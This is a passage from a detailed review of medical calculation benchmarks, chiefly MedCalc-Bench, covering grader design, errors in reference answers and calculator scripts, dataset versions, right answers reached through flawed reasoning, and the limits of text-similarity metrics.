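| AIME 2024 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 89.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.5 |

The gap is widest on MATH, where answers may be fractions or algebraic expressions with many equivalent forms. The patterns lose less than 5 points on GSM8K, which is the closest to clinical calculation because it consists of word problems with plain numeric answers. However, the smallest Qwen3 model was far less accurate than the patterns when used as a judge, giving the right verdict on GSM8K only 71.2 percent of the time.

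Other evidence suggests that rule-based graders tend to reject correct answers, while model judges tend to accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys studies of the automatic graders that developers use when training models. On math, at least 99 percent of the answers that rule-based graders accept are correct, but these graders accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. In one comparison on 500 math problems, a model judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers, while a rule-based grader accepted none but rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones. Some judges accept a response that consists of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase.

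Rule-based graders may reject a larger share of correct answers as models improve. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that these graders accepted a smaller share of correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, because the strong models solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write. Varied answer formats also lead rule-based graders to reject correct answers. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based grader accepted only 22.2 percent of answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and a model judge helped most in fields such as physics and engineering. Medical answers also come with units and in several formats, but most are single numbers, so a rule-based grader should accept much more than 22 percent of correct answers if the benchmark fixes the format and tests its parser.

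*MedPhysBench* supports this. In a pilot, Nusrat traced every failure of the three strongest models by hand and found four faults in the benchmark, three of them in how the grader read answers. He fixed these before the main run. Afterwards he read all nine answers that the grader had marked wrong for the four best models, and none had been marked wrong because of formatting. Even a working grader can still reject a few right answers because of their format. In *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026), a check of 100 outputs that had failed numeric matching found 89 errors, eight right answers presented in an unexpected way and three cases where the question was ambiguous.

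For a benchmark like MedCalc-Bench, it makes sense to use both methods in sequence. The program grades every response it can parse, and its acceptances can stand because they are nearly always right. The rejected and unparsed responses go to a model judge, which copies out the final value and unit without seeing the reference answer. The program then checks that the copied value appears in the response, converts the unit and applies the tolerance band, so the judge never has to decide whether 58.5 is close enough to 61. A person can read a sample of the responses that still fail.

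## Checking the reference answers and reference explanations

A grading program can apply its tolerance band correctly and still misgrade an answer if the reference answer is wrong. Mistakes in pairing the note with a calculator, extracting the values or computing the result can all make the reference answer wrong. The note may also lack information the calculator needs.

### How a reference answer goes wrong

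A reference answer may come from a calculator that does not suit the patient. Ye and colleagues present the case of a 55-year-old woman with liver tumors whose blood glucose had fallen to 33 mg/dL. Her note was paired with a formula that corrects the sodium level of patients whose glucose is too high. The formula adds 0.024 mEq/L for every mg/dL of glucose above 100, so in her case it subtracts 1.608 from the measured sodium of 141 and gives 139.392. The arithmetic is right, but the result has no clinical meaning. A model that declined to apply the formula would be marked wrong, while one that copied the measured sodium would pass, because 141 is within 5 percent of 139.392.

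The extracted values may also be wrong. Another patient, a man with severe acidosis, had a sodium of 136, a chloride of 101 and a bicarbonate of 5. These give an anion gap of 30 before any correction for albumin, which is a warning sign. The note doesn't mention his albumin, and GPT-4 apparently used his hemoglobin instead, 17.1 g/dL, which is impossibly high for albumin. The correction of 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) then subtracted 32.75, so the reference answer was −2.75 and no longer showed the high gap.

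A fault in a calculator's script can cause errors in every item for that calculator, while a misread value affects only one item. The script for the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots, gave a point to every woman, although the published rule gives that point only for pregnancy and certain other obstetric conditions.

Some notes support more than one answer. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a 51-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. His creatinine clearance is 60.6 mL/min with the first value and 30.3 with the second. Krohn-Grimberghe considers 30.3 correct because the creatinine of 2.0 comes from the first emergency or inpatient admission, but the benchmark's basic prompt template doesn't state that rule.

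### Reviewing the items and the code

*From Scores to Steps* removed 108 of 1,048 test items (10.3 percent) before evaluating any model, but it gives two accounts of the review. According to the main text, the researchers went through the data and a board-certified clinician checked every item they found questionable. According to the appendix, two clinicians reviewed the items double-blind. Under the first procedure, the clinician would not have seen any item that looked fine to the researchers.

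Almost all of the removed items shared a fault with other items. The researchers removed every item for four calculators: the due date calculator, whose equation contained a typing error; the Caprini score; the QTc calculator, with its unit mismatch; and APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care. The APACHE II script gave four points when the alveolar-arterial gradient, a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, was above 349 mmHg, but the guidelines give three points from 350 to 499 and four only from 500. The researchers also removed the items with reversed limits. Only one item, a FeverPAIN score for a sore throat, was removed because of an individual wrong answer.

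This pattern suggests that the review was better at catching faulty formulas than misread values, which someone has to find note by note. A later step in the same study supports this. The researchers drew 50 model responses for human annotators to grade, and two had wrong reference answers. After replacing those two, they found further labeling problems and finished with 46 responses. Six of the 52 items drawn were therefore unusable, although all came from just five calculators.

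Krohn-Grimberghe compared all 55 calculator scripts with the original publications, MDCalc's documentation or clinical guidelines. He also wrote tests for each script and used language models to help review the code. He found over 20 errors, most of which fall into four groups.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas and scoring rules | 9 | The factor for converting fentanyl patches to a morphine dose was 0.13 instead of 2.4 |
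| Bugs in running the code | 5 | A misspelled key, `liver_diease`, removed the liver disease points from the Charlson index |
| Thresholds | 3 | A blood urea nitrogen of exactly 70 mg/dL earned 4 points instead of 6 on the Glasgow-Blatchford score |
| Precision and rounding | 3 | The steroid conversion script rounded an intermediate result |

The number of errors is a poor guide to the number of wrong reference answers. The fentanyl factor makes a patch count for about an eighteenth of its proper dose, whereas the threshold error affects only patients with a value of exactly 70. Some of the corrections only update a score to a newer version. Krohn-Grimberghe replaced MELD-Na, a score for liver disease, with MELD 3.0, but an answer that uses the older rule isn't wrong if the question asks for MELD-Na.

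The misspelled key was easy to miss because the script found nothing under the wrong name but did not crash. In APACHE II, a similar mismatch between two names kept the script from ever adding the points for chronic ill health. *From Scores to Steps* dropped this calculator because of a different fault. Neither paper lists both faults, so a team that relied on one audit could have fixed the fault reported there and still got wrong scores.

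### Recomputing the answers blind

Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, work through the notes again, and reserved physicians' time for the disputed items. In the first phase, the model could search the web and had access to the whole record, including the reference answer, the extracted values and a description of the scoring logic. It was instructed to flag the answer only if it could identify a clinically meaningful problem. Ye and colleagues ran this check five times per item and counted an item as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. 279 of the 1,047 items (26.6 percent) met this threshold, across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team picked seven flagged items from his own field and agreed with the model on all of them.

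Seeing an answer can bias whoever checks it, so in the second phase the model received only the note and the question. It could look up the scoring rule, run Python and answer "unknown" if the note lacked necessary information. Ye and colleagues again used five runs and accepted an answer if four of them agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth came close. This produced new answers for 887 items, while the runs disagreed too much on the other 160. Of the new answers, 220 differed from the reference answer by more than 5 percent and 66 were "unknown", so 286 items, or 27.3 percent of the test set, were disputed.

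In the third phase, three physicians worked out their own answers to 50 of the disputed items. One physician handled each item, in most cases without seeing the original or recomputed answer. The physicians' answers matched the recomputed answers on 37 items (74 percent) and the original answers on 10 (20 percent). These rates don't describe the whole test set, because Ye and colleagues chose the 50 items from a list ranked by how much the original and recomputed answers disagreed, and the two agree on 601 other items. The comparison with the physicians was also more lenient than the benchmark's own rule, because an answer one point off still counted as a match for scores below 20.

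Ye and colleagues treat their estimate of 27 percent wrong or incomputable answers as a minimum, because the 160 unresolved items are hard and probably include more errors. But they also count the original answer as wrong in every dispute, and the physicians' answers matched it in 10 of 50. If the original answer were right in the same share of all 286 disputed items, about 229 would be wrong, or 22 percent of the test set. Errors in just over a third of the unresolved items would bring the total back to 27 percent, so the estimate is plausible, but it is not a strict minimum.

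The two automated phases gave similar totals, which is somewhat reassuring, but they may have flagged different items, and both used the same model. If Gemini misunderstands a scoring rule, all five runs may give the same wrong answer, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that physicians make mistakes and disagree with one another, which a design with one physician per item can't measure.

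They also measured how far the answers were from the physicians', using the symmetric mean absolute percentage error. For a physician's answer y and a benchmark's answer a, the error on one item is

2|y − a| / (|y| + |a|)

On the items with numeric answers, this averaged 72.7 percent for the original answers and 20.1 percent for the recomputed ones. Ye and colleagues extend the result to the whole test set and estimate an average of at least 19.8 percent for the original answers and at most 9.3 percent for the new ones. The 9.3 percent limit is doubtful because it depends on the original and new answers being within 5 percent of each other on all 761 undisputed items, and 160 of those have no accepted new answer.

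### Effects on scores and training

Wrong reference answers can make good models look worse than they are. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models with web search and code execution on the 887 items. The models scored between 62.5 and 69.4 percent when graded against the original answers. The same responses scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher when graded against the corrected answers, which combine the recomputed answers with the physicians' answers.

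Some of that increase may have occurred because most of the corrected answers come from a model with web search and Python, and the four models had similar tools. They may have looked up the same pages and made the same choices where a note was unclear. Abstention may also explain part of the increase, because the recomputed answer is "unknown" for 7.4 percent of the 887 items. A model that abstained on those items would be marked correct only with the recomputed answers.

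Errors in the training items can also affect the models trained on them. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards some of a model's responses, and training makes similar responses more likely. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 items with the same settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching recomputed ones. On the 887 test items, graded against the recomputed answers, the copy trained with the original answers scored 62.6 percent and the copy trained with the recomputed answers scored 71.4 percent.

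This comparison favors the second copy, because the same procedure produced its training answers and the test answers. The physicians' 50 items give a more independent check. Both copies scored 28 percent on them before training, and late in training the first averaged 38.4 percent and the second 51.9 percent. But the original and recomputed answers disagreed most on these items, so the gap should be smaller on typical ones. Ye and colleagues also tested both copies on MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, where the second copy led by only about one percentage point. The experiment clearly shows that a model learns the errors in its training answers, but it gives much less evidence that correcting them improves the model's general medical ability.

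### Versions of the dataset

These figures from Ye and colleagues are for version 1.0, which accompanied the published paper. In November 2025, the maintainers posted versions 1.1 and 1.2, each as a replacement for 1.0. In December, they opened a separate repository for MedCalc-Bench Verified, which they describe as the successor to 1.2.

The release notes are short, according to Ye and colleagues. They list fixes to the calculator code and replacements for some notes that didn't suit their calculators, but don't explain how the maintainers rechecked the answers, how their rules for excluding items changed or how the mix of items differs between versions. Ye and colleagues also found it unclear in what sense the Verified version had been verified. The test set grew from 1,047 items in version 1.0 to 1,100 in version 1.2, so a change in score between the two reflects new items as well as corrected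 answers.

That change can be large. Ye and colleagues ran two Anthropic models on both versions with the same prompt and Python. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7 percent on version 1.0 and 65.3 percent on version 1.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6 and 80.5 percent. Adding web search changed the scores much less, from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.3. Anthropic had reported 47.9 and 54.4 percent for these models without naming the version, but probably used version 1.0, since both figures are closer to those results. Anyone who compared them with another developer's scores on version 1.2 could easily mistake a difference between datasets for a difference between models.

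The Verified version still contains errors. Of the 58 items that GPT-5.2-Thinking got wrong on it, Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 to the reference answer or the grading. Ten of those came from the mismatched names in APACHE II. He attributed 29 to the model and considered the other 10 ambiguous. His review drew on the model's own assessment of its answers, which may have biased the count in its favor. It also covered only items that two models had failed, so it would have missed any wrong reference answer that either model matched.

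### Errors in the reference explanation

One function writes both the reference answer and the reference explanation, so a wrong value or a faulty rule usually makes both wrong. Suppose a woman's correct Caprini score is 5, but the function gives 6 and its explanation includes a point for being female. A model that applies the rule correctly will answer 5 and lose the answer mark. If a grader compares its explanation with the reference, the model will appear to have left out a point, so it will lose the explanation mark too. A model that makes the same mistake as the function will get both marks. In both cases, the two grades agree only because they depend on the same error.

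A faulty explanation may even contradict the note. The functions that Khandekar and colleagues wrote record any condition they don't find as absent, so the misspelled key probably caused the Charlson function to record liver disease as absent for every patient who had it. A grader that relied on such an explanation would penalize a model for correctly reporting the diagnosis.

Some errors affect only the explanation. Krohn-Grimberghe found that the displayed version of the Framingham formula, another way to correct the QT interval for heart rate, had a division sign instead of a plus sign. A model that wrote the formula correctly could get the right answer and still fail a comparison with the reference explanation. Recomputing the final answers can't reveal these errors, so someone also has to read the explanations. Because the functions use fixed templates, reading a few explanations for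 each calculator will expose most faults in the wording.

The explanation is still helpful for finding errors, because it shows which values the script used. An anion gap of −2.75 looks odd, but the auditor can see from an albumin of 17.1 g/dL in the explanation which value to check in the note. If the auditor then corrects only the answer, the explanation will still lead to the old one. It is better to correct the extracted value or the script, then regenerate both the answer and the explanation.

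### A procedure for checking a benchmark

The scripts are the best place to start, because one repair can correct many items. For each calculator, a tester can compare the results with the published rule for patients just below, at and just above every threshold. For a points score, the tester should also switch each criterion on and off and check that the total changes by the right amount. This test would have revealed the missing liver disease points and the extra Caprini point for women.

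The next step is to recompute every answer from the note and question alone. Several runs help filter out random mistakes, and using models from different developers makes a shared misunderstanding less likely. The comparison with the reference answers should follow the benchmark's own rules, including exact matches for scores, where a one-point difference changes the verdict.

Clinicians should then review the items on which the original and recomputed answers differ and those for which the runs produced no agreed answer. Ideally, two clinicians would work on each item without seeing any earlier answer, then discuss any disagreements. They should also review a random sample of the items on which the original and recomputed answers match, because both may be wrong and the audit can't otherwise give a reliable error rate for the whole test set. If they find no errors in 100 such items, the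 error rate among the matching items is probably below about 3 percent.

Clinicians need a way to record that an item has no single correct answer. Ye and colleagues use "N/A" both for missing information and for a calculator that doesn't suit the patient. Separate labels are more useful because maintainers can see what to repair and a grader can compare the label with the model's reason for abstaining.

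| Label | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The 87-year-old man's creatinine clearance | The value |
| Missing input | An albumin-corrected anion gap without an albumin level | Abstain and name the missing value |
| Unsuitable calculator | A correction for high glucose in a patient with low glucose | Abstain and explain why it doesn't apply |
| Ambiguous | Two creatinine values on different dates and no rule for choosing | None until the maintainers clarify the question |

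The prompt also needs to state the benchmark's rule for conditions that a note doesn't mention. Doctors often treat these conditions as absent, as MedCalc-Bench does, but a strict reader might answer "unknown". Without a stated rule, clinicians and models will disagree over items that contain no error. Ye and colleagues told the model they trained to answer "unknown" only when key information was clearly missing and couldn't reasonably be inferred.

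Researchers should report the dataset's version, release date and number of items with every score they publish. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets others confirm that they have the same file even if the maintainers later replace it under the same name. If only the reference answers change, researchers can rescore saved responses, but if a note or question changes, they have to run the model on that item again.

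## What an answer-only score cannot show

A right answer can come from a wrong calculation, even when the reference answer is correct and the grading program works as intended. *From Scores to Steps* gives an example from MedCalc-Bench about a 57-year-old man with diabetic foot disease and very high blood glucose. His measured sodium was 127 mEq/L and his glucose was 527 mg/dL. High glucose draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, so doctors correct the measured value. The formula named in the question gives this result:

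127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.25 mEq/L

The model used the wrong factor and forgot to subtract 100:

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.43 mEq/L

Its answer still counted as correct, because the 5 percent tolerance band runs from 130.39 to 144.11.

The range of accepted answers is 13.7 mEq/L wide, while the whole correction is only 10.25. The width depends on the final answer, most of which is the measured sodium that the model only had to copy from the note. Any correction between 3.4 and 17.1 would pass, so a model could correct by a third of the proper amount and still be marked correct. A model that made no correction and answered 127 would fail.

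The model's two mistakes also partly offset each other. Using the smaller factor lowers the answer by 3.4, and forgetting to subtract 100 raises it by 1.6. At a glucose of 300 mg/dL, the two errors cancel and the wrong formula gives the right answer. For a patient with a measured sodium of 127, the wrong formula passes at any glucose from 100 to about 1,270 mg/dL, so adding more items like this one would rarely expose it. A 1 percent tolerance would reject the answer of 135.43 but still accept the wrong formula at glucose levels between about 140 and 470 mg/dL.

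*From Scores to Steps* warns that such an error could lead to the wrong fluid or insulin treatment. In this man's case that is debatable, since the two values are only 1.8 mEq/L apart and both are in the normal range of 135 to 145. The wrong formula is more worrying than this answer because it could hide an abnormal result in another patient. With the same sodium and a glucose of 1,000, the correct result is 148.6, which is too high, but the wrong formula gives 143.0, which looks normal and would also pass.

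### Errors that cancel in a points score

Answers for rule-based calculators must match exactly, but two errors can still cancel. Suppose a 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation has high blood pressure, diabetes and varicose veins. The CHA2DS2-VASc stroke score gives a point for vascular disease, such as a past heart attack or peripheral artery disease, but varicose veins don't count. A model that omits the point for her age and adds one for her veins gets the right total.

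| Criterion | Correct points | Model's points |
|---|---|---|
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 0 |
| Female sex | 1 | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Vascular disease | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

With another patient, the same mistakes may not cancel out. A 70-year-old woman whose only other risk factor is high blood pressure should score 3, but this model would give her 2. US guidelines recommend a blood thinner for women with atrial fibrillation who score 3 or more, so the missing point could change her treatment.

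The CHA2DS2-VASc score allows 192 combinations of criteria, and 41 of them add up to 4. If a patient's correct score is 4, a model can therefore reach it through 40 wrong combinations. Errors that cancel out may be one reason GPT-4o scored much lower when *From Scores to Steps* graded the steps as well as the answer.

### Right answers with unsound explanations in other medical tests

Studies of other medical questions give some idea of how often right answers come with unsound explanations. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They used 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step, in separate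 sections. A physician from the relevant specialty, who had the journal's answer and explanation, then graded each section.

GPT-4V chose the right option for 81.6 percent of questions, compared with 77.8 percent for physicians who couldn't look anything up. But about 60 of its 169 right answers, or 35.5 percent, had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2 percent of right answers, the reasoning in 12.4 percent and the medical knowledge in 8.9 percent. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognize that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause.

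The 35.5 percent figure depends on who did the grading, because only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. When other physicians regraded 34 questions, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Physicians who answered more questions correctly themselves tended to find more flaws, so the others may have missed some. But graders could mark a section "partially correct" for minor inaccuracies, so some of the flaws may have been small.

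Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, report more favorable results for the same model. In October 2023, they tested it on image questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, including 150 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. A doctor, a nurse and a medical student compared GPT-4V's explanations with those of AMBOSS's experts, without knowing which was which. For the 95 questions that GPT-4V got right, there were 61 ties, and the evaluators preferred the expert's explanation on 19 and GPT-4V's on 15. For the 55 it got wrong, they preferred the expert's explanation on 47 and GPT-4V's on none.

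This doesn't contradict the finding from Jin and colleagues, because readers can like an explanation without noticing a mistake in it. Yang and colleagues counted factual and reasoning errors only for wrong answers, so their study doesn't show how often right answers had unsound explanations. They did check whether the explanations were complete. Of the 95 right answers, 75 had a comprehensive explanation and 80 interpreted the image. The other 15 didn't interpret it, although every question came with an image.

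For a reasoning model, the main evidence is a small study of DeepSeek-R1. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave it 100 MedQA questions, and it answered 93 correctly. They describe its reasoning on those 93 as sound, which suggests that a stronger model may make fewer hidden mistakes. But only one clinician reviewed the medical reasoning, and the analysis focused on the seven wrong answers. The paper doesn't report how many flaws the clinician found in the reasoning for the other 93.

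In one of the seven wrong answers, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached the right option, but its response gave the letter of a different one. The question was about a baby vomiting bile, and the correct diagnosis was a defect in how the pancreas had formed. Answer-only scoring treats this like any other wrong diagnosis, although a doctor who read the reasoning could have found the right one. The paper's error table attributes the error to fixation on the wrong diagnosis, which doesn't fit with reasoning that ended on the right option.

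*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, October 2026) also examined why models reject the wrong options. The study tested four open models on Spain's exam for doctors entering specialist training and asked for a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, then compared the reasons with physicians' published comments on 108 questions. In one example, MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer as the cause of a former smoker's newly clubbed fingertips. But it rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that the disease "is not usually associated" with clubbing, although it is a classic cause.

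| Model | Right when giving only the option (%) | Right when giving reasons (%) | Right answers with an unsound rejection (%) | Right with no unsound rejection (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 56 | 38 | 34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 | 73 | 19 | 59 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71 | 67 | 15 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77 | 62 | 13 | 54 |

The last column, which is approximate and calculated from the other results, shows how much a combined grade can differ from an answer-only score. Qwen3-8B got 56 percent of the questions right, but only about 34 percent without giving an unsound reason for rejecting another option. The models were no less confident in the answers with unsound reasons, so a hospital couldn't use confidence to find those answers.

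These rates may be too high. No physician checked the judge's grades, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that it sometimes misread a model's reason for rejecting a negatively worded option. The judge also counted vague reasons as wrong. The samples are small, and the 95 percent interval for Qwen3-8B runs from 27 to 51 percent. Asking for reasons also changed some answers and lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy by 15 percentage points, so the explanations from that run don't show whether a model has sound reasons for the answers it gives when nobody asks it to explain them.

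A single-choice score may show very little about newer models because they get nearly all the answers right. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems in Chinese, including GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3. On 319 single-choice questions about clinical guidelines, every system got between 311 and 318 right. The researchers also wrote open-ended clinical scenarios and used a program to grade the systems' answers against physicians' criteria. The systems earned 29 to 66 percent of the available points when the scenario stated the clinical question, and 18 to 45 percent when they received a laboratory report and had to identify the problem themselves.

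On the laboratory reports, the systems averaged 77 percent of the points for identifying relevant information but only 16 percent for their recommendations. Zhao and colleagues caution that the formats differ too much to attribute the lower scores to difficulty alone. The systems also lost some points for omissions rather than mistakes, because certain criteria required them to name a supporting source. The study therefore doesn't measure how often right answers came with unsound explanations. The rates from Jin and colleagues and from Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues come from older or smaller models and shouldn't be applied to the best models of late 2026.

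### Wrong answers with different causes

An answer-only score also combines wrong answers that need different remedies. GLM-4.6V scored 51.9 percent on MedCalc-Bench Verified, but its score rose to 81.5 percent in Krohn-Grimberghe's "open-book" experiment, where the prompt included the formula or points table, a definition of each input and the expected units. Much of the model's difficulty was in recalling formulas, which hospital software can easily supply. A hospital that saw only the first score might conclude instead that the model is bad at reading patient notes.

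Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that formula recall accounts for about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the right values in the note for 3 to 5. These estimates are rough, because GLM-4.6V may have used Python in the baseline run, which would have hidden some arithmetic errors, and GLM-4.7 gained about 50 points from the specification instead of 30.

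Other experiments also suggest that having the right formula matters more than doing the arithmetic well. *From Scores to Steps* tested a system that looks up the formula and does the calculation in Python. Under step-wise grading, it scored 64.7 percent, compared with 53.1 percent without Python and 25.6 percent without the lookup. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) gave two Qwen2.5 models the formula and the correct input values. Having them write a program instead of doing the arithmetic in text raised accuracy by 7.1 points for the larger model and 3.3 for the smaller one, though the 3.3-point gain could be due to chance.

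Krohn-Grimberghe also estimated how high scores on the benchmark could go. With the specification and instructions to work in steps, GLM-4.6V got 902 items right and 198 wrong. He gave the 198 to GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model, with the specification, web search and other tools, and it solved 140. Adding the two models' right answers gives the lower estimate:

(902 + 140) / 1,100 = 94.7 percent

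The upper estimate also includes the 19 items with a faulty reference answer or grading and the 10 ambiguous ones:

(902 + 140 + 19 + 10) / 1,100 = 97.4 percent

For both figures, Krohn-Grimberghe assumes that GPT-5.2-Thinking would also have solved the 902 items that GLM-4.6V got right. He considers this reasonable because GPT-5.2-Thinking is the stronger model, but he didn't test it, and stronger models sometimes fail on items that weaker ones solve. If GPT-5.2-Thinking had missed 3 percent of the 902, or 27 items, the lower estimate would drop to 92.3 percent. For the upper estimate, he also assumes that it would get credit for all 29 faulty or ambiguous items once they were corrected. Neither estimate is a firm limit, because a better model might solve some of the other 29 items, which he counted as GPT-5.2-Thinking's own errors.

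Tools can remove some errors and add others. Warner and colleagues examined items that models got wrong with access to Python and a calculator but right without them. A compressed version of GLM-4.7 had 219 such items, and in 47 percent of them its final message had no parseable answer. GPT-5.1 had 54, and in 44 percent of them it never called a tool. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 44, and in 13 of them the tool returned the right value but the model submitted a different one. An accuracy score counts all three failures as wrong answers, although a developer would fix the output format for the first and would have to change how the model uses tools for the other two.

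### Recent scores on MedCalc-Bench

Scores on the benchmark rose during 2026. The best result in Krohn-Grimberghe's early-2026 survey of published scores was 73.95 percent, for a model trained specifically on this task. In October, *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reported 86.73 percent on the Verified version. The paper also lists 86.24 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over five runs in which the model could write and run Python. Part of the rise may come from corrections to the dataset, since the earlier result used the original version.

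The two October scores, 86.73 and 86.24 percent, differ by about five items in 1,100, which is well within chance, but they come from very different systems. In the higher-scoring one, GPT-5.5 generated the calculator tools and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B extracted the values from the notes. Without the tools, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 69.46 percent. Someone who saw only the two October scores might think that the small model was as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.6, when much of its success depends on the tools.

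Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the calculations reflect current medical practice. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* points out that the reference answers come from the benchmark's own calculators, so an answer based on a formula that has since been replaced still counts as correct. One annotator compared the 55 calculators with the medical literature and raised concerns about 16 of them. The paper calls this audit preliminary, and doctors still use some of the older formulas.

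### When answer-only scoring is enough

Answer-only scoring is easy and repeatable, whereas even the physicians in the study by Jin and colleagues often disagreed about whether an explanation was flawed. It is also a good first filter. If a model gets only 40 percent of its answers right, a hospital can reject it without grading any explanations.

Fluent writing also has little effect on a program that compares answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) shows how a smaller and a larger Qwen model answered the same multiple-choice question. Their explanations were equally confident and had the same length and form, but the models disagreed on one anatomical fact, and one chose the wrong option. A grader who judged the writing could easily rate them equally, but comparing the chosen options with the reference answer separates them.

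The case for answer-only scoring is strongest when a tested calculator applies the formula and does the arithmetic. The model then supplies only the inputs, so it can't make the mistake in the corrected-sodium example. But a wrong input can still produce a passing answer. That patient's glucose was 527 mg/dL, yet with the right formula and a sodium of 127, any glucose value from 242 to 812 would give a result inside the band.

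Krohn-Grimberghe recommends scoring the extracted values separately from the final answer. If the model passes its inputs to the calculator in labeled fields, a program can compare each one with the value stored in the benchmark. This takes little more work than checking the answer and doesn't require a model judge. It would catch a misread glucose value, and in a points score it would catch both the missing point for age and the extra one for varicose veins.

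## Comparing a free-text explanation with a reference explanation

Most medical questions have no labeled inputs that a program can check against stored values. The model writes a few paragraphs, and the benchmark may include a reference explanation of similar length. A grader can measure how similar the two texts are, or check which points in the reference explanation appear in the model's. With either method, errors in the reference explanation carry over into the grade.

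### Measuring text similarity

BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on translation and summarization, count shared words. BLEU takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the model's text and finds the share of each that also occurs in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE that medical studies often use, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the usual score is

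2L / (m + n)

A reference explanation for a stroke score might contain the sentence "The patient has a history of heart failure". The table compares two other sentences with it.

| Model's sentence | Meaning | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has no history of heart failure | Opposite | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Doctors have previously diagnosed him with heart failure | Same | 0.25 | 0 |

All three sentences have eight words. The negated sentence shares seven words with the reference, so its ROUGE-L score is 14/16. The paraphrase shares only "heart failure" and scores 4/16. Its BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Both measures therefore score the negated sentence higher, even though it would wrongly lower the patient's stroke score by one point.

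BERTScore handles paraphrases better. It uses BERT, a language model, to turn each word or piece of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities. It does this in both directions and combines the two averages.

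Negation is still a problem because the average gives one changed word little weight. If the other seven words matched perfectly, the negated sentence would score 0.875 even if "no" had zero similarity to anything in the reference. In practice, "no" also slightly changes the embeddings of the words around it. In an explanation of 400 words, a single "no" has even less effect on the score.

### How similarity scores relate to human ratings

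*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested such measures on medical explanations. Its dataset contains 1,524 cases from the Clinical Challenge series of the medical journal *JAMA* and 308 exam-style questions from Medbullets, a study platform. Each question comes with an expert's explanation of the right and wrong options, averaging 632 words for *JAMA* and 413 for Medbullets. Chen and colleagues gave seven models the correct answer, asked them to explain why it was better than the other options, and scored the explanations with 11 automatic measures.

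Most models got similar scores. On Medbullets, six of the seven had ROUGE-L scores between 0.30 and 0.33. Poor explanations also got a few high scores. MedAlpaca, a medical model that repeated sentences from the prompt instead of explaining the answer, ranked first on a measure of consistency with the question. PaLM 2, an older Google model, led on two measures of similarity in meaning. But its explanations often only described an option, for example by defining low blood potassium, without saying why that option was right or wrong.

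Chen and colleagues also had people with advanced degrees in medicine or healthcare rate GPT-4's and PaLM 2's explanations for 30 Medbullets questions. Three people rated each explanation for correctness and relevance from 1 to 5, and for completeness by counting how many of the five options it properly justified. The table shows how four of the automatic scores correlated with the ratings of GPT-4's explanations. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. BLEURT is a version of BERT trained on human ratings of similar texts, and G-Eval has a language model rate the explanation without seeing the reference.

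| Human rating | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT | G-Eval coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Relevance | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

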